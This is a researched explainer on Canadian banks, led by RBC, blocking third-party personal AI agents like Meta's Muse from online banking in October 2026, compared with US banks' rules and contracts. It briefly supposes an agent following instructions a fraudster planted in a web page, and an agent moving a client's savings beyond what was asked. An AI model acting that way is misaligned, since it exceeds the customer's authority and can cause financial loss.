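# RBC and other Canadian banks' block on personal AI agents in online banking, October 2026

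## What is a personal AI agent, and how does it reach a bank account?

Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), one of the country's largest banks, confirmed on 28 October 2026 that it had decided to block third-party personal AI agents from its online banking, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026). Bank of Montreal (BMO) said the same day that it does not permit them either. Global News' *AI agents banned by several of Canada's biggest banks as fears grow* described other large banks taking first steps to limit the agents.

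A personal AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks for one person, such as booking a trip, answering email or paying a bill. A chatbot only answers questions and retrieves information, leaving the person to do the rest. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, gives the example of email, where a chatbot helps to draft a reply, while an agent could in theory receive the message, work out an answer and send it. At a bank, an agent can open the bill-payment page and fill it in, instead of just explaining where it is as a chatbot would.

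Banks have their own assistants. RBC describes its assistant, NOMI, as a set of AI tools that help clients stay on top of their finances. Wealth Professional's *Research highlights generational split on openness to using AI for financial management* reports that NOMI runs the automated saving, budgeting and cash-flow features in the RBC mobile app. So RBC does not object in principle to software that manages a client's money. But RBC supplies NOMI, runs it for clients who have already logged in, and can switch it off. A third-party agent comes from another company, and the bank controls neither the software nor the machine it runs on.

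### Meta's Muse

The agent at the centre of the dispute is Muse, which Meta launched on 8 September 2026 for adults in the United States. To the user it looks like a text-message thread. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that Muse runs on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) in Meta's cloud, with a built-in browser that the user can watch. Muse has a free tier, and subscriptions cost $20 or $100 a month.

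Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate on a person's behalf, and that keeps working after the person closes the app. The browser is the important part for banks, because it lets Muse try to use any site a customer can use in one, even if the site's owner has no arrangement with Meta.

A bank's website also needs a password. Meta says that any credentials a person shares, including passwords typed into the browser, go into secure storage on the virtual machine, and that Muse can use them without seeing them. A separate program called the Sentinel checks whatever leaves the machine. SiliconANGLE reports that it looks for an existing policy that allows the traffic, and Meta says it asks the person for permission when needed. Muse also checks with the person before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase,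 and keeps a record of what it has done.

These are Meta's descriptions of its own product, and they leave out that the password still sits on a machine in Meta's cloud, which a bank would care about. Hiding the password from the AI model makes it harder for the model to leak it, but doesn't remove it from that machine. Meta has promised a later version that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it", which suggests that the launch version offers no such guarantee.

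Muse's finance feature instead uses Plaid, a data aggregator that passes bank data to other apps with the customer's consent. McGuirk (2026), in *Plaid powers Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, lists what a user can share through it: balances, transactions, investment holdings, mortgage information "and more". Muse can then use the actual figures to give advice on a budget, a subscription or a debt. McGuirk, who handles AI partnerships at Plaid, also writes of users who "take action" through conversation. But the Plaid products she names (Transactions, Investments, Liabilities and Balance) only supply information and do not move money.

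Canadians could use Muse in October, as Meta had opened it to Canada on 18 September (Blake, 2026, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada*). Eleven days after that opening, Meta launched a version for Canadian small businesses, which connects to tools such as Shopify and the accounting program QuickBooks (Quintet, 2026, *Meta Launches Muse for Small Business in Canada*).

It is unclear whether the finance feature came with it. McGuirk counts more than 12,000 financial institutions and apps in the United States and does not mention Canada, and Blake's examples of what users can connect are email, calendars and Instagram. Plaid does connect to Canadian banks for other apps. Wave's *Supported account types for bank connections* lists Plaid connections in both countries. The feature might have used those links, but neither company promised it to Canadians in its launch announcement.

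Muse's browser does not depend on Plaid, so despite this gap a Canadian could still send Muse to a bank's ordinary login page. RBC said the ban might disappoint the small portion of its clients who use such tools. It did not say in its statement how many clients that was or how they connected.

Muse's rivals include ChatGPT, which gained a personal finance feature on 15 May 2026, at first for US subscribers to OpenAI's Pro plan. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Taps Plaid to Connect Bank Accounts* reports that they can connect accounts through Plaid, see a dashboard and ask questions about their money. ChatGPT can also save "financial memories", such as a wish to keep a certain sum in a chequing account, to use in later conversations, according to OpenAI's help pages. Blake likens Muse to another general-purpose agent, Grok Bot from SpaceXAI.

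### The password route

Credential sharing means giving one's banking username and password to another person, company or program, which then logs in as the customer. The program often then collects account data by reading the pages meant for the customer, which is called screen scraping. Both practices predate AI agents. Budgeting apps relied on them for years, using scripts that programmers wrote for each bank's pages and had to repair whenever a page changed. An agent doesn't need such a script because it can read an unfamiliar page and work out which button to press, whether the page is a list of transactions or a payment form.

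Suppose a customer types "pay my electricity bill" into Muse. Meta's announcement doesn't include an example of a bank payment, so the steps below combine Meta's general description of how Muse uses websites with how a bank login usually works.

1. Muse opens the bank's login page in its own browser, on the machine in Meta's cloud.
2. The customer types the username and password into that browser, or the machine fills in a pair that it stored earlier.
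3. If the bank texts a one-time code to the customer's phone, the customer enters that too.
4. The bank's system checks the details, finds them correct and opens a session, exactly as it would for the customer.
5. Muse finds the bill-payment page, picks the electricity company from the list of payees and enters the amount, which it may have read in the customer's email.
6. Muse shows the customer the payment and waits for approval. Then it submits the form.

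The last step is the least certain. Meta gives emails and purchases as examples of sensitive actions, and a bill payment presumably counts as one. But the pause is a feature of Muse that the bank doesn't require, and another company's agent might not have it.

By the end of this sequence, the customer's password is also on a machine owned by a company that has no contract with the bank. The bank sees a correct login followed by a series of clicks, and it records the bill as paid by the customer. It may notice that the session comes from a data centre instead of the customer's usual phone or laptop, but nothing in the login itself identifies an agent. Meta and the software company Sierra are developing a protocol called Poppy that would let an agent identify itself.

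Once logged in, the agent can do whatever the customer can do in that session. It could pay other bills, send transfers, add payees or change the mailing address. The customer asked for one payment, but the password does not limit the agent to that payment, and the bank cannot restrict the agent alone while it cannot tell the agent from the customer.

Muse's users can withdraw its access by disconnecting a service at any time, but this works only if Meta's software does what Meta says it does. Changing the banking password is the sure method, though it also cuts off every other app that relied on the old one. The bank can end a session it recognizes as an agent's, but the password stays valid until somebody changes it.

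### The token route

With an access token, the customer sets up a connection once, and the agent uses it afterwards without logging in. The token is a revocable digital key that lets a program do specified things in an account without holding the password. The program presents the token to the bank's API, an interface for requesting data or actions from another program without using the pages made for people.

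1. In the agent's finance section, the customer picks a bank from the aggregator's list.
2. The aggregator sends the customer to the bank's own website or app, and the customer logs in there.
3. The bank shows what the aggregator is asking for, and the customer chooses which accounts to share.
4. The bank issues a token to the aggregator that covers those accounts and those permissions.
5. From then on, when the agent needs a balance or a list of transactions, the aggregator requests it with the token and passes the answer along.

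Only the customer and the bank have the password. The bank knows that a program is making the request, which aggregator the program belongs to and which customer consented. It can log these requests separately from the customer's own visits.

In the electricity bill example, the kind of connection that Plaid announced for Muse lets it find last month's payment to the electricity company, check that the account holds enough for this month's and remind the customer of the due date. Muse cannot pay the bill, because the token doesn't let it make payments, so the customer has to do that in the bank's app.

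An agent can pay companies that accept cards without logging in to the customer's bank. Muse can check out with Link, a Stripe payment service that generates a one-time card to hide the customer's real card details, so it could pay on the electricity company's website. BMO, CIBC, RBC, Scotiabank and TD have joined a Visa programme that tests agent-initiated card payments with live cards and real merchants, according to Wealth Professional's *Would you let a bot trade your stocks*. RBC can consistently test these payments while blocking agents from online banking, because a card payment gives the bank a single transaction to approve or decline, whereas a login opens the whole account.

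Either the customer or the bank can end access by token. The customer can remove the connection in the agent's settings or in Plaid Portal, Plaid's page for managing such links, without changing the banking password. NerdWallet, a personal finance company that uses Plaid, warns its users that an institution may decide to limit or stop data sharing, and that Plaid may then remove the institution from its list, sometimes permanently. Data that has already left the bank may remain stored after the connection ends. Google's *Manage your accounts linked with Plaid (US only)* explains that Google deletes its copy of the transaction history when a user removes an account from Google Pay, but Plaid continues to store data for accounts that the user has linked to other companies' services.

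A connection through an aggregator does not always use a token. Plaid imports transactions by a mix of open banking and data extraction, depending on the bank, according to FreshBooks' *How do I set up a bank connection with Plaid?*. Open banking here means customer-authorized sharing through APIs. Data extraction generally means that the aggregator logs in with the customer's password and scrapes the pages, so the customer has given the password to Plaid instead of to the agent. Large US institutions have largely moved to the API method. Sage Intacct's *Recommended standard connections for bank feeds* lists American Express cards and Bank of America retail accounts among those that Plaid reaches that way. Customers can usually tell which method is in use by where they enter the password. If they enter it on the bank's own page, the aggregator never receives it.

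### Read access and write access

Read access is permission to see balances and transactions but not to move money. Write access is permission to start payments or transfers, or to make other changes to an account. A banking password gives both, so a customer who shares one just to have an agent monitor a balance also gives the agent the ability to move all the money out of the account.

A token can allow an agent to read account data without allowing it to move money. The bank enforces this limit, which makes it firmer than relying on the agent to ask first. If Muse misunderstood a request, or followed an instruction a fraudster had planted in a web page (prompt injection), a read-only token would not let it send a transfer. The token would not keep the data private, however, and a year of transactions can reveal a person's employer, landlord, pharmacy and debts.

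JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, supports only one of the two routes. A spokesperson told Hong (2026), in *'You don't want rogue agents'*, that when the bank detects an outside agent using customers' banking credentials, "we do not allow it". In the same statement, the bank supported customer-authorized data sharing through open banking providers. Under this policy, a service like Muse's finance feature can still give advice, such as pointing out that a bill is due, but without write access it cannot carry out tasks such as paying it from the bank account.

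A bank can also give an agent limited write access. In August 2026 the German bank Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Hong reports that customers could have these assistants analyze a portfolio, set up a savings plan or place a trade. The customer had to approve each trade, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money.

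## What did RBC and the other Canadian banks decide?

In October 2026, RBC decided to block outside agents from logging in, about a week after its chief executive first publicly raised the idea. Scalable Capital instead restricts what an agent can do inside an account.

### How RBC reached its decision

RBC's chief executive, Dave McKay, told Bloomberg TV in the week of 19 October that the bank was considering blocking Muse from accessing customer information. Banks in the United States had already detected personal AI agents inside customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*.

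RBC had still not made a final decision when *RBC's AI chief sounds the alarm over AI agents* (Chouiekh, 2026) appeared on 22 October. In that interview, Bruce Ross, the bank's head of AI, said that RBC would not let agents like Muse into its systems without sufficient safeguards. The bank also needed to be sure it could prevent unauthorized activity by agents, and to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. RBC spokesperson Briana D'Archi declined to tell Chouiekh what a ban would look like or how the bank could keep agents out.

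RBC announced the decision on Tuesday 27 October in a memo to all staff from Naim Kazmi, head of technology and operations, and Erica Nielsen, head of personal banking. They wrote that RBC had carried out a full security review of the technology and its functions, according to 凤凰网's *加拿大最大银行对AI下封禁令* (2026), a Chinese article that relays Bloomberg's reporting. They concluded that letting personal AI agents into the bank's systems could create an unacceptable risk for clients, and described the ban as consistent with RBC's guidelines on responsible AI.

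RBC told its customers the same day in an article on its website. That evening, McKay wrote on LinkedIn that the bank appreciates how AI can save people time, but that "nothing is more important than the security of client information". He added that for AI to spread through the wider economy, "trust will matter as much as capability".

The ban was public on Tuesday, 27 October, although some reports date it to the 28th. RBC spokesperson Jeff Lanthier had already confirmed the memo to Bloomberg, and 凤凰网 published its article that evening, Toronto time. The later date comes from the statement Lanthier gave The Canadian Press on Wednesday.

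### What the ban covers

In that statement, Lanthier said RBC would deny third-party personal AI agents "direct access to authenticated RBC digital properties", which include online banking. Several of these words narrow the ban.

"Authenticated" properties are the pages and app screens that require a login. They include online banking and presumably the mobile app. RBC's *Electronic Access Agreement*, the contract that clients accept for these services, groups online and mobile banking together as "Digital Banking". An agent can still read RBC's public information, such as mortgage rates or branch hours.

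"Third-party" excludes RBC's own assistant, NOMI. "Personal" is harder to interpret because it describes the agent and not the account. If the owner of a small company wanted Muse for Small Business to log in to the company's RBC account, the bank would have the same security reasons to refuse, but it is unclear from Lanthier's wording whether the ban applies.

The word "direct" matters most. Suppose two clients want to know how much they spent on groceries in September. One has Muse sign in on RBC's login page with her password and read her card statement. RBC bars this even though no money moves. The other has linked his account to an app through a data aggregator, which fetches his transactions with an access token and passes them to an agent. That agent never visits RBC's login page, so it has no direct access to online banking in the ordinary sense of "direct."

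On this reading, connections through aggregators remain open. But the reading depends on a single adjective, because Lanthier did not mention aggregators in the statement that BNN Bloomberg carried.

It is less clear whether the ban covers an aggregator that logs in with the client's password. The aggregator enters online banking directly, but it logs in with an ordinary script, even if an AI agent later receives the data. Chouiekh reports that this kind of screen scraping breaks the terms of service of some big Canadian banks, but that the banks have mostly been reluctant to block it because so many customers rely on apps that use it. RBC announced a ban only on AI agents, and treating every automated login as an agent's would cut off those customers too.

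Muse users in Canada may not yet be able to use the aggregator route, so a client who was using Muse to check a balance or pay a bill at RBC may have to go back to the bank's app.

Such a client should also change the banking password, because RBC's block does not remove it from Meta's cloud. The client has reason to tell the bank as well. In *Always Practice Safe Banking*, RBC promises, with conditions, to repay losses from unauthorized transactions that happen after a client reports that somebody may know a password.

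### RBC's reasons

RBC gave different reasons to different audiences. Kazmi and Nielsen warned staff about agents acting beyond what the client expects and about exposure to liability. In the article for customers, the bank cited fraud and consumer harm, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026). Lanthier spoke to the press more generally about safety and security.

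The fraud argument concerns outsiders, who might steal the stored password or trick the agent into making a payment. But an agent can also do something the client didn't expect when no criminal is involved. For example, a client might ask an agent to make sure the rent payment clears. If the chequing account is short, the agent might move money out of savings that the client had set aside for taxes. Better protection against theft would not prevent this, because the client gave the agent the password and the agent did what it took to be its job.

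This argument supports a ban only on agents that can move money. RBC's concern for client information explains why it also blocks agents that only read account information. Another, practical reason is that an agent that logs in with a password to check a balance can also reach the transfer page.

Liability is the vaguest of the reasons. Kazmi and Nielsen listed it among the risks to clients, which suggests they were thinking of a client left with a loss. RBC is exposed too, because a client may deny having asked for a transfer and expect the bank to repay it. Ross had said five days earlier that RBC needed to establish who is responsible in such cases. By blocking the agents, the bank avoids that question for new transactions, at least as long as the block works.

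凤凰网 also sees a commercial contest behind the ban, in which AI companies want to become the place where people manage their money and banks want to keep control of the account. RBC does have business to protect, since customers who ask Muse about their spending have less reason to open RBC's app. Ross also told Chouiekh that the bank expects its own AI to generate $700 million to $1 billion in enterprise value by fiscal 2027. But RBC has not given this as a reason, and a bank that wanted to keep outside agents away from its customers would probably not join Visa's tests of card payments by agents.

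Kazmi and Nielsen told staff what the security review concluded, but the reported parts of their memo describe no incident or loss. CBC, Canada's national broadcaster, asked the major Canadian banks whether they had seen agents operating in accounts, as US banks had. None answered that question, according to TVB USA's *加拿大多間銀行禁止 AI 代理存取客戶帳戶 提醒切勿向 AI 透露密碼* (2026), a Chinese-language account of CBC's survey. So it is unclear whether RBC acted on something it found in its own systems or on the news from the United States.

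### The other banks

BMO spokesperson John Fenton said on 28 October that, to protect clients, the bank does not let AI agents access its digital properties or carry out transactions. His wording is broader than RBC's because he did not limit it to third-party agents or direct access.

Fenton was probably referring to transactions inside online banking, since the statement, taken literally, would also rule out card payments by agents, which BMO is testing with Visa. Wealth Professional says the Visa programme lets banks test, in a controlled environment, how a card is enrolled for an agent and how a transaction is approved. When BMO joined, it told customers that "AI driven commerce is still emerging" and that the bank was preparing for it.

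RBC, BMO, CIBC and TD said that, to protect sensitive information, they would bar third-party AI agents from directly accessing clients' accounts, TVB USA reported on 29 October. CIBC and TD gave their positions to CBC. TD added that customers should never reveal their passwords to anyone, including an AI agent.

Scotiabank told CBC that it would limit agents' access to its banking platforms while it monitors concerns about them. This could mean blocking some agents and admitting others, or letting agents view accounts but not make payments. Scotiabank did not say it would ban agents, and it was the only one of the five banks that presented its position as provisional.

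National Bank had not replied to The Canadian Press by the afternoon of 28 October, and later lists of banks that block agents do not name it. Its spokesperson Alexandre Guay told The Logic, for an article about screen scraping, that the bank was the first Canadian financial institution to release a secure feed that lets customers share data without disclosing their credentials. Neither the feed nor the lack of a reply shows whether the bank permits AI agents.

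### Three banks, four or more?

Press reports differ on how many banks were involved, mostly because the banks responded at different times. On the afternoon of 28 October, The Canadian Press had confirmation only from RBC and BMO. By the next morning, Lagerquist (2026), in *BMO, CIBC, RBC, TD Bank block personal AI agents*, named BMO, CIBC, RBC and TD. On 2 November, MobileSyrup's *Canadian banks blocking AI agents amid security concerns* (2026) listed CIBC, RBC, TD and "other banks", which could include BMO. Strickland (2026), in *Canada’s Big Banks to Block AI from Accessing Personal Bank Accounts*, named the same four banks as Lagerquist on 12 November.

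Four banks said they block agents. Scotiabank would be a fifth if its limits count as a block. On the first day, Global News distinguished banks that ban agents from banks that are taking initial steps to limit them.

Forster (2026) writes in *The promise and perils of using AI agents for banking* that TD "followed suit" with an announcement on 4 November, eight days after RBC. TD published its own page on AI agents that day, but it had given CBC its position by 29 October, and MobileSyrup included TD in its coverage on 2 November. TD had not yet responded when The Canadian Press published its report on the afternoon of 28 October, so TD's position probably became public between then and the next morning.

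The table uses the date each position became public. "Visa tests" means the programme for card payments by agents, which does not involve logging in to online banking.

| Bank | Date (2026) | What it bars | What it allows | Reason given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBC | 27 October | Direct access by third-party personal AI agents to services behind a login | Visa tests; probably connections through aggregators | Fraud, consumer harm, actions beyond clients' expectations, liability | BNN Bloomberg; PYMNTS; 凤凰网; Wealth Professional |
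| BMO | 28 October | Access by AI agents to its digital properties, and transactions by them | Visa tests | Protecting clients | BNN Bloomberg; Wealth Professional |
| CIBC | 29 October | Direct access by third-party AI agents to clients' accounts | Visa tests | Protecting sensitive information | TVB USA; Wealth Professional |
| TD | 29 October; own page on 4 November | Direct access by third-party AI agents to clients' accounts | Visa tests; API connections for apps the customer approves | Protecting sensitive information | TVB USA; Forster; Wealth Professional |
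| Scotiabank | 29 October | Some access by AI agents; extent unclear | Visa tests; some access, extent unclear | Concerns that it is monitoring | TVB USA; Wealth Professional |
| National Bank | No stated position | Unclear | A secure data feed that needs no shared password | None | The Logic |

### New decisions and old rules

Some of what the banks announced was already in their rules. TD's *Your Security and Fintech Apps*, which was on the bank's website by June 2026, warns customers that sharing their credentials breaks the TD Online Banking Agreement. The warning covers companies that use "a robot or other automated process" to log in as the customer. A TD customer who typed a banking password into Muse's browser in September had therefore probably broken the agreement before TD announced anything about AI agents.

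On the same page, TD accepts that customers will connect outside apps to their accounts through an API, and explains that they can change or end these connections under "Manage Linked Services" in online banking. TD's October position was about direct access, so the bank probably still accepts agents that get their data through these API connections.

Earlier in the year, TD told customers not to share their passwords and disclaimed responsibility for any harm if they did. In October it said it would block agents itself. Under the earlier rule, customers who used an agent anyway did so at their own risk, but a block stops the agent even if the customer accepts that risk. It also requires the bank to recognize agents, which the contract did not.

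RBC's ban is the clearest case of a new decision. McKay had said publicly that the bank was still considering the matter, and a security review and a memo to all staff followed. Lanthier told The Canadian Press that the bank had "decided to block" agents, BNN Bloomberg reported, but RBC has not said how it enforces the ban.

BMO's position looks more like an existing rule. Fenton said the bank "does not permit" agents and gave no start date. Lagerquist included BMO among banks that "will block" them, which could describe new enforcement or just be a reporter's summary of four similar answers. CIBC's position became known because a journalist asked, and it could be an existing rule or a new one. Scotiabank's limits are probably new, since the bank linked them to concerns it is still monitoring.

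The banks objected to shared passwords before Muse existed. Their trade association, the Canadian Bankers Association, has said it supports a ban on screen scraping, according to The Logic. AI agents gave the banks a stronger reason to act on their objection, because a budgeting app's script typically only collects data, while an agent with the same password can make payments.

### How many customers, and for how long?

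Of these banks, only RBC is reported to have indicated how many clients the ban affects. It gave no figure, only "a small portion", which at a bank with millions of clients could still be tens of thousands of people.

Surveys of AI use don't show how many customers let an agent log in to their bank accounts. Wealth Professional cites a TD survey of more than 2,500 consumers in which the share using AI for personal finance rose from 10 percent to 55 percent in a year. Somebody who asks a chatbot to explain a mortgage counts as a user in such a survey, but doesn't need to give it a banking password. The number who let an agent log in must be much smaller, and RBC may not know it precisely if it cannot tell every agent from a customer.

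The four banks that block agents gave no end date in their reported statements. 凤凰网 interprets RBC's position as non-negotiable. But in his interview, Ross objected to agents that come in without sufficient safeguards, which implies that RBC might admit one that had them. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has taken a similar position. Chouiekh reports that, with support from Canada's banking regulator, it urged financial institutions to verify the identity of AI agents and restrict their access to sensitive information. RBC has restricted access but has not said publicly what an agent's maker would have to show before the bank let the agent in.

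## How do the Canadian measures compare with those of US banks?

The largest US banks and the brokerage Charles Schwab announced their positions on AI agents between 13 and 22 October 2026, shortly before RBC did. Their main rule, like RBC's, is that an outside agent may not log in with a customer's password. JPMorgan and Citi added that customers could still share their data through open banking providers, an assurance missing from the reported Canadian statements. In November, several US banks also changed their contracts to hold customers responsible for what their agents do.

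### JPMorgan Chase

Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, said on the bank's 13 October earnings call that it would not allow "just any outside agent to come in inside the company" because the risk to clients and to JPMorgan was too great, Hong reports. Mon Guide Finance's *JPMorgan, Schwab, Citi* (2026), a French comparison of the US firms' positions, reports that he also said there could be thousands of rogue agents.

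"Just any" could mean that JPMorgan refuses every outside agent, or that it would admit some after checking them. Dimon also said the bank was building tools to protect customers. In the Chinese translation in 财联社's *美银、花旗出手，限制AI Agent* (2026), he says JPMorgan will block outside agents until those tools are ready, which would make the rule temporary. But he gave no date and named no test that an agent could pass.

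The bank's spokespeople described the rule in two ways. The statement to Hong was about agents that obtain customers' banking credentials, and it supported data sharing through open banking providers. A spokeswoman told CNBC that the bank currently blocks external agents from acting on behalf of retail customers (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). This second description could cover an agent that never sees a password, such as Muse reading a balance through Plaid.

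JPMorgan's actual rule is probably the narrower version. Mon Guide Finance reports that outside tools can view some JPMorgan data but cannot send money or pay bills. The EconoTimes headline, *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), also refers to only some credential-sharing services.

JPMorgan is also testing Smart Cash, a feature that moves money between a customer's JPMorgan accounts. So the bank is willing to let software move a customer's money if the software is its own and the money stays at JPMorgan.

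### Charles Schwab

Schwab has said more than any of the banks about how often it stops agents. Chief executive Rick Wurster said on 15 October, "We are blocking unauthorized agents who try to log in on behalf of clients." On 28 October he told a conference of financial advisers in Boston that Schwab might see a particular agent try to log in "30, 40, 50 times" in a week, Cohen reports.

Wurster concluded that few clients want to hand their credentials to an agent. The numbers are small for a firm that holds $13.33 trillion in client assets. But they count login attempts, so one agent could account for several, and they exclude any agent that Schwab failed to recognize. Schwab was also already blocking agents, and a client whose agent fails once may not try again. None of the Canadian banks has published a comparable count.

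Schwab's reasons resemble RBC's. Wurster told Bloomberg that neither the firm nor the client controls an outside agent, and that it is unclear who is responsible if something goes wrong, according to 金融界's *划清界限* (2026), a Chinese report on companies that shut agents out.

Unlike RBC, Schwab has built a separate server for AI models to connect to. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside data and tools. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) describes a limited trial in which traders can connect one AI model to this server. Schwab handles the authentication, so it knows that a model is connecting and for which client.

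Through an MCP server, a model can use only the functions the server provides. A client could ask the model how much cash is in the account, but the model could not send that cash to another bank, because the server has no function for doing so. Schwab enforces this limit itself, as a bank does with a read-only token.

Reports differ on what a connected model can do. 金融界 and Mon Guide Finance describe the server as a way to look up balances and research. But Wurster said on the October call that some clients are "trading through LLMs and APIs" and that this is growing. LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots. Those trades may go through a separate API for active traders, or the server may allow more than the two reports suggest.

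Schwab's rule against moving money prevents a thief or a mistaken agent from sending a client's money elsewhere, but it doesn't rule out write access. A model that sells the client's shares, perhaps at a bad price, has changed the account even though the proceeds stay at Schwab.

Schwab has also joined Anthropic's Claude for Financial Advisors, which lets advisers read client data but not change it. Schwab offers ordinary investors its own assistant, Charley. Its rival Robinhood is far more permissive and has let customers connect outside agents since May 2026. These agents can trade shares and make card purchases without approval for each transaction.

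### Citi and Bank of America

Citi gave the clearest statement of any US bank. It bars outside agents and assistants from signing in to customers' accounts or making transactions inside its digital banking platforms, according to *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access* (Sunil, 2026). Customers can still authorize "limited, read-only access" through "certain Citi-approved open banking providers".

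Under this statement, a Citi customer could let an agent read account data through an approved provider and then pay bills in Citi's own app. But the statement covers only "certain" providers, so Citi can limit which ones a customer may use. An agent that relies on an unapproved provider would have no permitted way to read even a balance.

Bank of America's position is less definite. Chief executive Brian Moynihan told CNBC on 14 October that the bank believed strongly in "a human in the loop" to authorize money leaving an account. He did not want customers to say later that an agent had moved their money and they did not know why or where it went. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that the bank is limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorizes.

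An agent that logged in with a customer's password, filled in a payment form and waited for the customer to approve it would meet Moynihan's condition, which concerns payment approval, but would break RBC's ban on the login itself. Muse is supposed to wait for approval like this before sensitive actions. Even so, on 27 October, the day RBC announced its ban, Bank of America urged customers not to share their bank passwords with AI assistants.

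Bank of America is also talking to agent makers about how to allocate liability, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). This suggests that the bank expects to admit agents in some form.

### Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo

The October evidence on Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo comes mainly from Axios' 22 October report that agents were operating in customers' accounts. Sunil writes that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking third-party agents from its platforms. A spokesperson for the bank said it had not observed rogue agents there, so the block seems to have been a precaution.

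Barmann (2026) goes further in *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts*, saying that Morgan Stanley banned "all third-party access to customer accounts". This is more likely a loose summary of the block on agents than a literal description. A ban on all third-party access would also cut off budgeting programs and aggregators, making it the broadest ban in either country. Neither article quotes the rule.

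Mon Guide Finance, citing Axios, says only that Wells Fargo was restricting agents' access. That word and the October reports behind it leave unclear whether the bank refuses agents or just limits what they can do. The bank's own wording came in November, in its customer contract.

### The new contracts

The terms that Citi and Wells Fargo introduced in November mostly make customers responsible for agents that gain access. This differs from Barmann's description in October of banks rewriting their terms of service to ban agents.

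Citi added Section H, "Use of Third-Party Artificial Intelligence ('AI') Agents", to its online agreement. According to the notice at the top of the agreement, the new terms "caution against your use of third-party AI agents" and cover the customer's responsibility for what those agents do.

송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, a Korean article that draws on several US reports, describes the section in detail:

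- Citi defines an agent as software that acts for the user or on the user's instructions, however much or little it does on its own.
- If a customer gives an agent login details, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorized by the customer. The same applies to anyone else who obtains those details from the agent, including a hacker.
- Citi has no duty to check whether the agent's actions match what the customer asked for. The customer is responsible even if the agent misunderstood, except where the law provides otherwise.
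- Citi can block or disconnect an agent at any time without notice.
- A customer who lets an agent in also lets Citi share personal information with it, and Citi's privacy policy does not cover what the agent does with that information.

These terms seem inconsistent with Citi's statement in October that it does not permit agents to log in. Citi probably included them because it can't catch every agent and wants the contract to cover those it misses. If a customer's agent gets through, Citi may therefore disconnect it halfway through a task and hold the customer responsible for what the agent has already done.

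Wells Fargo's new online access agreement took effect on 24 November. It treats an AI agent as a representative of the customer and every transaction a representative makes as authorized, even one the customer did not want or intend, 송 reports. The headline of PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) summarizes the change. The agreement specifies how Wells Fargo will classify an agent's transactions, but it doesn't make clear whether the bank will let the agent log in.

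PNC changed its terms on 18 November, and Citizens emailed its customers the same week to warn that they are responsible for everything an AI assistant does. By 29 November, Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) had reported similar warnings from JPMorgan and Bank of America.

US restrictions on agents were tighter in early December than in October. No large bank had announced that it would accept agents' password logins. Schwab was the main firm expanding access, with plans to open its MCP trial to more clients and AI models. Many banks were considering read-only access for agents, according to Sunil.

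### The two countries side by side

The table compares the largest banks in each country. Schwab appears where its rule differs from the banks'.

| Point | Canada | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login with the customer's password | RBC, BMO, CIBC and TD refuse agents; Scotiabank limits them | JPMorgan and Citi refuse agents, as does Schwab; reports say Morgan Stanley does too; Bank of America limits access and warns against sharing passwords; Wells Fargo's rule is unclear | BNN Bloomberg; TVB USA; Cohen; Sunil; 송 |
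| Read access through an API | TD accepts it for apps the customer approves; RBC probably does; BMO and CIBC have not made clear whether agents may use it | JPMorgan supports it; Citi allows it through providers it approves; Schwab offers it through its MCP server | TD; Hong; Sunil; EconoTimes |
| Write access | No bank has announced it for outside agents in online banking | JPMorgan and Citi do not allow it; Bank of America wants a person to authorize money leaving an account; Schwab bars transfers, but some clients trade through AI models | BNN Bloomberg; Mon Guide Finance; Albu; Cohen |
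| How the rule became public | RBC's staff memo and customer article; spokespeople's answers to reporters | Chief executives' remarks to investors and on television; spokespeople's statements; new contract terms in November | 凤凰网; TVB USA; Cohen; 송 |
| Reason given | Fraud, client information, agents exceeding instructions, liability | Security, liability and loss of control; concern about deposits, raised with regulators | PYMNTS; 凤凰网; Hong; 财联社 |
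| Exceptions | The banks' own assistants; tests of card payments by agents with Visa | The firms' own assistants; approved data sharing; Schwab's trial | Wealth Professional; Sunil; EconoTimes |

### Are the Canadian bans broader?

The Canadian banks' rules are close to those of the US banks. The Canadian bans can sound broader because RBC "decided to block" agents and BMO "does not permit" them, while JPMorgan and Citi explained what customers could still do. Citi refuses to let agents log in or transact directly within its digital platforms, and BMO does not let them access its digital properties or carry out transactions. The main difference is that Citi also described an exception for data sharing, while BMO's reported statement mentions only the ban.

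BMO might have left out the exception because it doesn't have one, or because its spokesperson was answering a question about logins and saw no need to discuss aggregators. RBC, CIBC and TD limited their bans to "direct" access, which suggests they too were thinking of logins. TD also explains on its website how customers can manage the apps they have linked through an API.

"Block" can therefore mean refusing only to let agents log in with a password, or refusing to let them have the data by any route. JPMorgan and Citi have made clear that they refuse only password logins, and TD appears to do the same, judging by its public pages. RBC and CIBC probably also refuse only password logins. The published wording from BMO and Morgan Stanley is consistent with either meaning.

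The effect on customers may still differ between the countries. JPMorgan and RBC both refuse to let Muse log in, but a JPMorgan customer in the US can connect the account through Plaid instead, so Muse can read the balance and warn that a bill is due. If Muse's Plaid connection doesn't work in Canada, an RBC customer there has no way to give Muse live account data, even if RBC would allow it.

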